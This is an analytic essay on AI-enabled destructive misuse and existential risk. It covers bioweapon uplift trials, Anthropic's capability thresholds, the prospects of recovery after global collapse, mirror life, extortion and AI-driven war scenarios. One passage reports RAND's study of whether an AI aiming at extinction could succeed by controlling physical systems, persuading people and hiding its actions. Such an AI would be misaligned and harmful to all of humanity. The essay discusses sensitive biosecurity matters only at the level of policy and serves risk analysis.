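Amodei argues that such attacks have been rare because the people who could carry them out mostly don't want to. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill strangers, and can attack a school, but lacks the skill and discipline to make a biological weapon. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated. He fears that AI will break this correlation by guiding the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

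As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people have the necessary skill and one in ten million of them has the motive, the expected number with both is 0.01. If AI extends the skill to 100 million people, and one in a million of those has the motive, the expected number is 100. The spread of skill accounts for a factor of 1,000 in that increase. The lower rate of motive among experts accounts for only a factor of ten, so the worry would remain even if experts were no more peaceable than anyone else.

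Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which may seem to count against this argument. Amodei replies that we should expect this if attacks are difficult, because only capable people succeed at them and become known. He predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, many less capable people who want to carry out attacks would begin to do so, as they already do with crimes that require little ability.

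Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a political hacker with stolen access to AI systems and several cybercriminals out for money who each ran campaigns against many victims. The company estimates that such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. It chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such campaigns are. These attackers also wanted money, secrets or political effect, and far more people have those motives than want mass death.

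Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not choose to. The attacker might well catch the disease. An epidemic is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Even with an AI's guidance, the work could also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience for it.

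He accepts all this as possible but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change for no clear reason, and some attackers have already used AI, though not for biology. He adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. He also thinks future weapons might let an attacker select victims by ancestry, which would create a new motive. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years and across millions of people.

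The objection and the reply are mostly about the number of attempts. Amodei's claim that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once" is true only if an attempt is likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, one determined person is a small danger, but a thousand are a large one. His argument is strongest if AI makes success likely and not just possible, and he offers much less evidence for that than he does that people with terrible motives exist.

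### Aum Shinrikyo, Ivins and Kaczynski

Of Amodei's three examples of capable people who wanted to kill, Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that lack of ability has prevented disasters. The cult's attempt to make biological weapons failed even though it had money, followers and a virologist, Seiichi Endo, who had trained at Kyoto University. (Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader, who was Shoko Asahara.) Aum also counts against the objection about motive, because a whole organization chose biology, worked at it patiently and was willing to kill at random. It fits the negative correlation between skill and motive less well, since the cult recruited and kept educated people, and a group can bring together skill and motive that rarely occur in the same person.

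Bruce Ivins had far more ability than Aum. He was a biodefence researcher for the US Army, and Amodei writes that he "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before any trial. If he was responsible, a career and professional training didn't restrain him. Amodei says the attackers in his three examples didn't use contagious agents because they lacked the ability, but for Ivins this is only one possible reason, since someone who sends letters to chosen addresses may not want an epidemic. The case gives the objection some support, because a person with rare skills and access to a laboratory apparently killed far fewer people than an AI-assisted novice might, according to the more frightening forecasts. It also supports Bostrom's advice to screen laboratory staff, since AI would have added little to what Ivins already knew.

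Theodore Kaczynski comes closest to the kind of person AI might help most. He had a doctorate in mathematics but no training in biology, strong ideological motives, and enough patience to build bombs and avoid the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei believes that models are now approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon, and Kaczynski fit that description. But he mailed bombs to particular people whose work he blamed for the harms of technology, and nobody knows whether he would have preferred a plague if he could have made one.

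These cases don't provide a rate, because they are famous for being unusual and the people who lost interest or gave up early left no record.

### Governments, and a trend nobody has found

Focusing on terrorists may also leave out the most capable people, those working for states. Richard Ngo argued in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that state military programmes have probably produced most of the worst biological weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, ran an enormous secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Ngo thinks that starting from states could reverse some policy conclusions. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download looks reckless if terrorists are the main danger, but states will have strong AI for attack whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves.

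His argument holds only to the extent that states are the larger danger, because an open model that helps defenders also helps a cult. States have the ability, but they are few and easier to deter. In the formula, states would make few attempts, each with a relatively high chance of success, while a large number of amateurs would make many attempts, each with a low chance. The two groups also overlap. Ivins had his skills and access because a government employed him, so a state that never intends to use a dangerous agent may still put it within reach of someone who does.

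The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, questioned whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had never seen a data series showing that guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking were giving individuals more power to do damage, though people often said so. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are and found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams to support them.

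Hanson also distrusted extreme scenarios as a guide to policy. We can imagine unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent and others that it would cause, and he saw no good way to weigh them against each other. He noted that Bostrom hadn't claimed the world is vulnerable. Bostrom leaves that question open, though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable.

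Hanson's demand for data is fair, and it is a good reason not to treat Joy's "empowerment of extreme individuals" as a decades-long trend. But it is a weaker guide to the future, because a weapon that becomes easy to make only once someone finds the method would leave no earlier trend to measure. A weapon's cost also matters little to someone who steals it, as a commenter on his post pointed out about unguarded Soviet warheads. The post predates ChatGPT by four years, and researchers can directly test whether AI now gives unskilled people dangerous abilities.

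### What happened when novices used AI

The largest public test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

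The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain this difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per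 cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely. The AI group also got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

An uplift of 1.4 would change the earlier arithmetic only a little. If, for illustration, AI raised an attack's chance of success by that factor, from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would rise from about 10 to 13 per cent, or to 23 per cent at the top of the interval. Ten times as many attempts with no uplift would raise it to 63 per cent. The trial couldn't measure whether AI leads more people to try, and its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them will improve.

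Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and those who used AI more didn't do better. One explanation for why AI helped so little is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, dispute that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had then succeeded, which made the manual work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them, and only 29 made choices that could have worked. The success rate in the manual part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent,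 rather than 21.

The models had often given wrong advice at that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but they tested the advice and not novices following it, and the 29 who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest to begin with. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue more generally that security shouldn't rely on people lacking laboratory experience. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, which is relevant but doesn't measure what beginners can do.

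### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies' own tests give more worrying results, partly because some of them measure planning, where one would expect a chatbot to help most, rather than laboratory work. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 Anthropic let one group use Claude, its AI model, for basic biological procedures and found no sign that it helped. In a later test, people spent up to two days writing a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists groups of only eight to ten people for that test, small enough for one or two unusual participants to shift the result. Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood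 of success in several areas. The interval that Hong and colleagues found for laboratory tasks includes a doubling but not a tripling.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but found this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who were already well resourced. Anthropic reached the same verdicts on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it said that Mythos 5.1 had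 CB-1 capabilities and still fell short of CB-2, a judgment it held "with some uncertainty".

CB-1 describes the change that Amodei fears, in which people with ordinary training gain skills that only specialists used to have. CB-2 is more relevant to Ngo's states and other strong organizations, which could already make known weapons and would gain most from help with new ones. These are Anthropic's judgments about its own products, and saying that a model could "meaningfully help" someone doesn't establish how likely that person is to succeed. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

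There is also some evidence about who asks AI for help with such work. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 in which researchers used Claude for work that could have helped to develop biological weapons, and the company then banned accounts. Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to a summary of a *New York Times* analysis on the Greek news site enikos.gr. These users seem to resemble Ngo's programmes more than disturbed loners, although a company may notice a professional's detailed questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones. Work on dangerous pathogens can also serve medicine or defence, so a blocked request isn't necessarily an attempted attack. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the *Times* that models like Claude have so far had relatively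 little net effect on biosecurity risk.

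## When a catastrophe is irreversible

A successful attack could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover. Recovery is much harder after a seizure of power, because a ruler with lasting control can prevent it. He can use AI surveillance to find anyone who organizes against him, for as long as his systems work. Power-seizing misuse is permanent almost by definition, because if he lost that ability within a few years, we would not call his control lasting.

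A group that only destroys has no hold over the people it fails to kill. They are free to farm, reopen factories and teach their children, and the damage is permanent only if something else stops them. The probability of an existential catastrophe from destructive misuse is therefore a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given a catastrophe)

Suppose the chance of an attack causing a global catastrophe this century is 5 per cent. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of failing to recover from such an attack, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. If the chance of failing to recover is 20 per cent, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 per cent.

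The second factor probably rises steeply with the death toll, so a single average can mislead. In a hypothetical example, an attack that kills a tenth of humanity has a 5 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 0.1 per cent chance of being permanent. An attack that kills 99.9 per cent of humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20 per cent chance of being permanent. The larger attack is 50 times less likely but contributes four times as much existential risk.

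Recovery can fail in three ways. Everyone may die, the survivors may never rebuild an industrial civilization, or they may rebuild it only for the same kind of weapon to ruin it again.

### Killing everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in May 2025, examines whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They left aside whether an AI would ever try to kill everyone, and they doubted that numerical forecasts of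 extinction help policymakers.

The RAND team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. Deliberately heating the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases could make it uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling it "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

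RAND's researchers found the pandemic scenario harder to judge. They could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team decided that an engineered pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the attacker would have to take further action to find and kill them.

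They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and would not happen by accident, but Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day cause it.

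RAND studied a hostile AI, but its list also applies to people who misuse an obedient one. Some people already want human extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group, argued for it and mentioned engineered viruses as a means. A human group can also do some of the physical work itself. The hardest requirement is to keep going after society collapses. The attackers would be sick or in hiding like everyone else, and the data centres that ran their AI would probably have lost power. A dozen people could perhaps start the pandemic, but they would struggle to hunt down the last island communities.

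The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that the study's standard was too strict, because an attacker who wants control doesn't need to kill everyone first. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI, or a team of people led by one, has control, it can bring about extinction later by any means and over any length of time. This is a good objection to using RAND's results as an estimate of all extinction risk from AI, but it is much weaker when applied to destructive misuse, because the perpetrators never gain control and so can't use it to kill the survivors later.

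A minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Luisa Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 in a 2020 post on whether the collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction. A smaller population would have more inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

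She considers three catastrophes and judges whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of humanity killed at first | Other damage | Survivors at first | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
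| 99.99 per cent | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Even if these judgements are right, many more people could die. In the first case, she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would all fail worldwide. If they did, people could live on leftover supplies for one to ten years, and she expects several tens of millions to survive after that by farming, hunting and gathering. The collapse would then have killed nearly all of the four billion people who survived the disease.

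Much of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million people each, the chance would be 92 per cent, but only if each group still had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, which would require that almost nobody in a group of a million could learn to survive.

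An engineered disease is the kind of disaster most likely to break the assumption that groups survive or die out independently. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the disease persists and eventually reaches every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, whether there are eight groups or eight thousand. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between groups would make her calculation too optimistic. She also worries that survivors might avoid each other for fear of infection, leaving each group too small to last.

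She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which is far above the minimum viable population. If 80,000 people survived at random, a city that once had 10 million inhabitants would have about 100 left. If 8,000 survived, it would have about ten, who would have to feed themselves, get through droughts and outbreaks, and find other people.

There are still strong reasons to think that a disease resembling known ones would not directly cause human extinction. Biologists who reviewed 833 extinctions of animals and plants could attribute only 31 to infectious disease. Remote populations also give humanity some protection already, and planned refuges could add to it. *Pandemic refuges* lists proposals for shelters on islands, underground and under the sea, some large enough to hold a minimum viable population. *Optimizing Island Refuges against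 global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) examines islands for this purpose. But no disease in history was designed to leave no survivors, so the record of natural outbreaks is weaker evidence about such a disease than about an ordinary pandemic.

### Surviving without rebuilding

Humanity could also survive for thousands of years without regaining what it had lost. Rodriguez explored this possibility in a second piece, which she drafted between October 2019 and April 2020 and published more than two years later. She warned on publication that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She starts by assuming, pessimistically, that the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and agriculture and live by hunting and gathering.

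She expects agriculture to return. People in several parts of the world developed it separately after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so a suitable climate is probably enough. Industry is more doubtful because the industrial revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention. The lack of a second case doesn't settle the matter, because goods and ideas already travelled so widely that British methods would have spread before anyone else could invent their own.

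Rodriguez estimates the wait by assuming that an industrial revolution is equally likely in every year after agriculture begins. Her best guess is an average of 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the average might be 90,000 years.

Unlike the first farmers, survivors would find engines, tools, books and seed stores, and a pandemic would leave far more of these intact than a nuclear war. But they would have fewer easily reached fuels and minerals. Rodriguez estimates that what remained would make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast as humanity's first rise to industry. Her best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000.

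She then asks whether something natural, such as an asteroid, would kill everyone first. She estimates the risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. On that basis, she puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Even if the wait averaged 90,000 years, the chance of a natural extinction coming first would be only about 9 per cent.

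These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the calculation assumes that survivors will recover if they have enough time and estimates only the chance that a natural disaster will stop them first. It can't measure the chance that some obstacle would permanently prevent them from rebuilding industry, and it leaves out wars and new weapons. If human conflict added a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of extinction, a recovery that took 3,700 years would fail about 31 per cent of the time.

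Loss of knowledge is one possible obstacle to recovery. Rodriguez describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, including the Franklin expedition, whose members could not hunt in the Arctic as the Inuit did. Most city dwellers might do no better. But she estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them know how to live without modern systems. A greater danger comes a lifetime later, when everyone who ran a power station or a chemical works has died. Books would preserve some of that knowledge, but people would need time and schooling to use them.

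Institutions may matter as much to recovery as books. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, stresses that individuals lack the resources to restore an industrial economy, and expects states to be more useful than archives. He also considers whether a changed climate or persistent disease would limit the technology that survivors could sustain. By the time Rodriguez published her draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could last hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

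"Never" is a demanding condition, though. A dark age of 5,000 years would be an immense loss, but it would still end. Permanent stagnation requires an obstacle that no later attempt overcomes, and an attack that mainly kills people and leaves the climate and soil unchanged doesn't obviously create one.

### A weapon that people remember

Bostrom describes an obstacle of this kind in the aftermath of his "easy nukes" scenario, where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a few common materials. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon their cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under strict surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors remember how the bomb worked, so if their descendants learn to make sheet glass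 and generate electricity again, they also regain the bomb. Even if they have forgotten the secret by then, physicists will rediscover it.

Bostrom says such a vulnerability lasts until people either find an affordable way to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage or lose the technology needed to make it. If protection is impossible and technology doesn't regress, the world is permanently vulnerable. Humanity's future could then be ruined even without extinction, because each recovery from a collapse would bring back the means to cause another.

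How much this adds to the risk depends mainly on the chance of finding protection in time. Suppose a first collapse has happened, and every collapse has a 2 per cent chance of being final, through extinction or permanent stagnation. After each recovery, people either find protection or suffer another collapse. If they have an even chance of finding it, the probability *x* that some collapse is final satisfies

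*x* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × *x*

and comes to about 4 per cent. If their chance of finding protection is only 5 per cent each time, *x* is about 29 per cent. If protection is impossible, a final collapse is certain sooner or later. A small risk per collapse can therefore become a large one if nobody ever closes the vulnerability.

RAND's study supports part of this reasoning. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND warns that a surviving population "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". That could be a natural disaster or another attack with the same weapon.

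But Bostrom designed his imaginary weapon to be as hard to escape as possible. It needs only things that a recovering society would have long before it could stop a nuclear explosion. A biological attack that depends on AI needs chips, electricity and a laboratory. A collapse that destroyed those would make the attack impossible for a time, and people who regained them would probably regain vaccines and disease monitoring too. They would also know what had happened before. This protection is weaker if AI is needed only to find the method. Someone could write the method down, and a later attacker might then need a laboratory but no AI. The danger would last if people could use the written method again before they had a reliable defence.

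Bostrom doesn't think a vulnerable world is doomed, since better policing and global governance could prevent the attacks even if no technology could block them. Repeated catastrophes look less certain with engineered disease than in his story, because defences against disease have worked before. Nobody knows whether they could work against everything future attackers might make.

### Mirror life

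The arguments for survival depend on some people resisting the disease, others staying out of its reach, and enough plants and animals remaining to feed the survivors. Mirror life is a proposed technology that might prevent all three. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, and known life relies on one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

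In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror life. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science*. A long technical report published with it considers both accidental and intentional routes to disaster. Some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology. Kevin Esvelt also signed, as did Drew Endy, who judged that AI models have so far had little net effect on biosecurity.

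Two of the scientists later restated their concern in Think Global Health, writing that mirror bacteria could resist many human immune mechanisms and that someone could build them within 10 to 30 years. The technical report also describes possible harm to animals, plants and the environment.

If that is right, the danger differs from a pandemic in ways that matter for Rodriguez's argument. A community can close its borders to keep out infected visitors, but this would protect it much less from an organism that lived and spread in the surrounding soil or water. Survivors who escaped infection might still lose their crops. The same organism could also eventually reach distant groups, so their fates would be linked. Whether any of this would happen is uncertain, because there is no mirror bacterium to test and the scientists are reasoning from what they know of ordinary bacteria and immunity.

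The response so far has mostly been discussion. The signatories called for a broad debate, and several of them planned meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where other scientists could scrutinize their findings. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, *The Biologist*, examined what steps were being taken a year after the warning.

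Nobody yet knows how to build mirror life, so a cult can't misuse it, and if scientists stop short of building it, others will have less to copy. But AI that speeds up biology could make it possible sooner. Mirror life is therefore a weak reason to expect extinction in the next few years, but a strong reason not to assume that humanity would survive any biological disaster.

### Why the second probability is harder to estimate

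Researchers can add to the incomplete evidence about the first factor, the probability of a catastrophe, by counting past attacks, studying natural pandemics and testing whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. But they can't run a trial of recovery from global collapse, and no such collapse has ever happened for them to study.

The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. Some historians even think the survivors' greater wealth per person helped industry develop later. This is some evidence that a very high death toll is not enough by itself to end a civilization. But medieval villages grew most of their own food, whereas a modern city depends on power, fuel and goods from other continents. Experts disagree about what would follow if half of humanity died today. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization and supervised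 Rodriguez's research, thinks civilization would probably collapse at that death toll or a lower one. Rodriguez and most of the experts she interviewed think a worldwide collapse is extremely unlikely.

The historical record behind Rodriguez's figure of 1 in 870,000 a year also has a built-in bias. Only a species that has survived can look back at its history, so humanity would find a record of survival even if it had been very lucky.

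Few people have studied recovery from a global catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else, and notes that governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which they may no longer exist. Much of the quantitative case for recovery therefore comes from one researcher's first attempt, and she no longer fully trusts part of it.

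Existential risk is the chance of a global catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to recover from it, so the same proportional error in either factor changes the result equally. Two people could study the same attacks and laboratory trials and agree on a 5 per cent chance of a global catastrophe. If one put the chance of failing to recover at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10, their estimates of existential risk would differ by a factor of 100.

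## Cases that mix destruction and control

An attacker can seek both control and destruction. Someone who could kill millions may prefer to use that threat to demand obedience, and a government that starts a war to gain control may end up with nothing worth controlling. An AI might also cause destruction without any human asking it to, and people trying to prevent destruction might take control themselves. The classification of each case depends on its outcome, which may not be what anyone intended.

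### Extortion

Bostrom notes that hackers have already cut off cities' vital services to extort money, though he thinks far fewer people would threaten to use nuclear weapons.

An extortionist's victims have to believe that he will attack if they refuse and that he won't if they obey. Let *p* be the chance of an attack if they refuse and *q* the chance if they obey. If an attack would cost them *L* and obedience costs *C*, they do better to obey when

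(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Extortion works best for someone who seems willing to carry out an attack but would clearly rather not. Suppose the payment demanded equals a twentieth of the damage an attack would do. Paying is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of attack by more than 5 percentage points. A criminal gang might have a 10 per cent chance of attacking if refused and a 1 per cent chance if paid, a difference of 9 points, so the victims should pay. For a doomsday cult the chances might be 95 and 93 per cent, a difference of only 2 points, so they should refuse. The cult's threat is much easier to believe than the gang's, but its promise not to attack if paid is almost worthless.

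A first attack can make later threats more credible. Bostrom mentions that a state that had shown it was willing to use nuclear weapons might find it easier to coerce other countries. An extortionist could also set up a machine to attack automatically unless he stops it, so that nobody can count on him being too afraid to attack.

An extortionist who threatens catastrophe would find it hard to turn the threat into lasting control. He has to keep his weapon safe from everyone he is threatening for as long as he wants to rule them. If they have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding and disabling it, his threat has only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. A second group with the same weapon could also make opposite demands, and nobody could obey both. He can avoid these problems only by using his victims' early obedience to disarm them, for example by making them hand over their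 AI systems and their police. That would be power-seizing misuse, whereas an attack after they refuse would be destructive misuse.

Defenders gain little by making the same threat because, as Christiano observed about bargaining, they would be threatening to destroy what they own. But they can search for the weapon and prepare for its use. An extortionist has to reveal that he exists and then give them time, so capable defenders help more against a long extortion than against a surprise attack.

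### Destroying one side and ruling the rest

An attacker who can protect his own side may kill most of his enemies and govern whoever is left. Bostrom calls a similar scenario "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one explosion can destroy other weapons over a much larger area. Whoever struck first would destroy the other side completely and survive fairly well.

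He calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Fear of the other side's attack could be enough to make them strike, even if they have no wish to destroy civilization. He adds that new technology might make conquest profitable again by making land or raw materials more valuable.

If an attacker wins and permanently rules the survivors, the case is power-seizing misuse, however many people have died. Classifying by death count alone would group it with a pandemic released by a cult. But the attacker may be wrong about his own safety. Bostrom points out that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. An attacker who made a similar mistake might ruin his own country too and end up ruling nobody.

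Whether equally capable defenders help depends on whether they can retaliate. Suppose two equally strong states each keep 100 units of what they value if neither attacks, and nothing if the other strikes first. If striking first would leave a state with 80 units, it does better to strike once it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival is about to. If the rival could retaliate and leave it with only 5 units, striking first would be better only if that chance exceeded 95 per cent. Equal strength therefore keeps the peace only in the second case. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

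A ruler could also turn on his own population, as Kaczynski imagined a ruthless elite doing. Today that would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Bostrom observes that a centralized AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He thinks they would often weaken the motive for mass killing too, because the police could keep the ruler in power without it, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living using a small share of its income. This reasoning does not cover a ruler who kills out of hatred rather than for advantage.

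### A war that nobody wins

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with futures that contain vast suffering, considers war perhaps the most worrying route from AI misuse to existential catastrophe. Its *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (December 2024) gives two reasons: new technologies have often proved destructive in war, and some weapons that AI could improve, particularly biological and cyber weapons, seem feasible soon and may be cheap to develop and hard to regulate.

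The overview summarizes Martin's longer report, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), which describes a series of imagined disasters and scores each out of ten for plausibility and severity. The plausibility scores are for a world ten to twenty years ahead in which AI has transformed the economy and mostly does what its operators want. A severity score of ten means certain existential catastrophe.

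| Scenario | How it ends | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War | The US and China fight over Taiwan and ruin the biosphere | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm leads to nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
| 2084 | China conquers the world and rules it | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology worldwide | 3 | 5 |

Martin says the scores come from intuition and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more research, but they are unreliable as probabilities. For instance, a severity of 7 for a nuclear war is hard to reconcile with his statement that nuclear war alone probably doesn't threaten extinction, unless civilization is very unlikely to recover.

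The 60 Second War begins as a contest for control between China and the United States. Both governments believe a lead of a few months in advanced AI could bring absolute dominance, so each fears permanent defeat if it waits. China invades Taiwan, perhaps to seize its chip industry, and the United States defends the island. Both sides have let AI direct much of the fighting, which moves too fast for anyone to recall their forces. Each side also doubts it could still retaliate if it waited. The war leaves too few survivors to maintain the population, and neither government rules the world. Judged by its outcome, this is destructive misuse, though nobody involved wanted to destroy civilization.

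The least convincing step in Martin's argument is the use of weapons worse than nuclear ones. He admits that an indiscriminate biological weapon has little military value and that states have been reluctant to use such weapons. He replies that the Soviet Union kept a large programme for years anyway. This shows that states will build weapons of doubtful military value, but not that they would use them.

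In Catalytic Conflict, NATO mistakes a Russian exercise for an attack and strikes first. Russia, whose conventional forces are losing badly, then turns to nuclear weapons. Nobody was trying to dominate or destroy the world. The Center counts reckless uses of AI as "misuse", whereas a definition limited to deliberate harm would exclude the false alarm but include the decision to use nuclear weapons.

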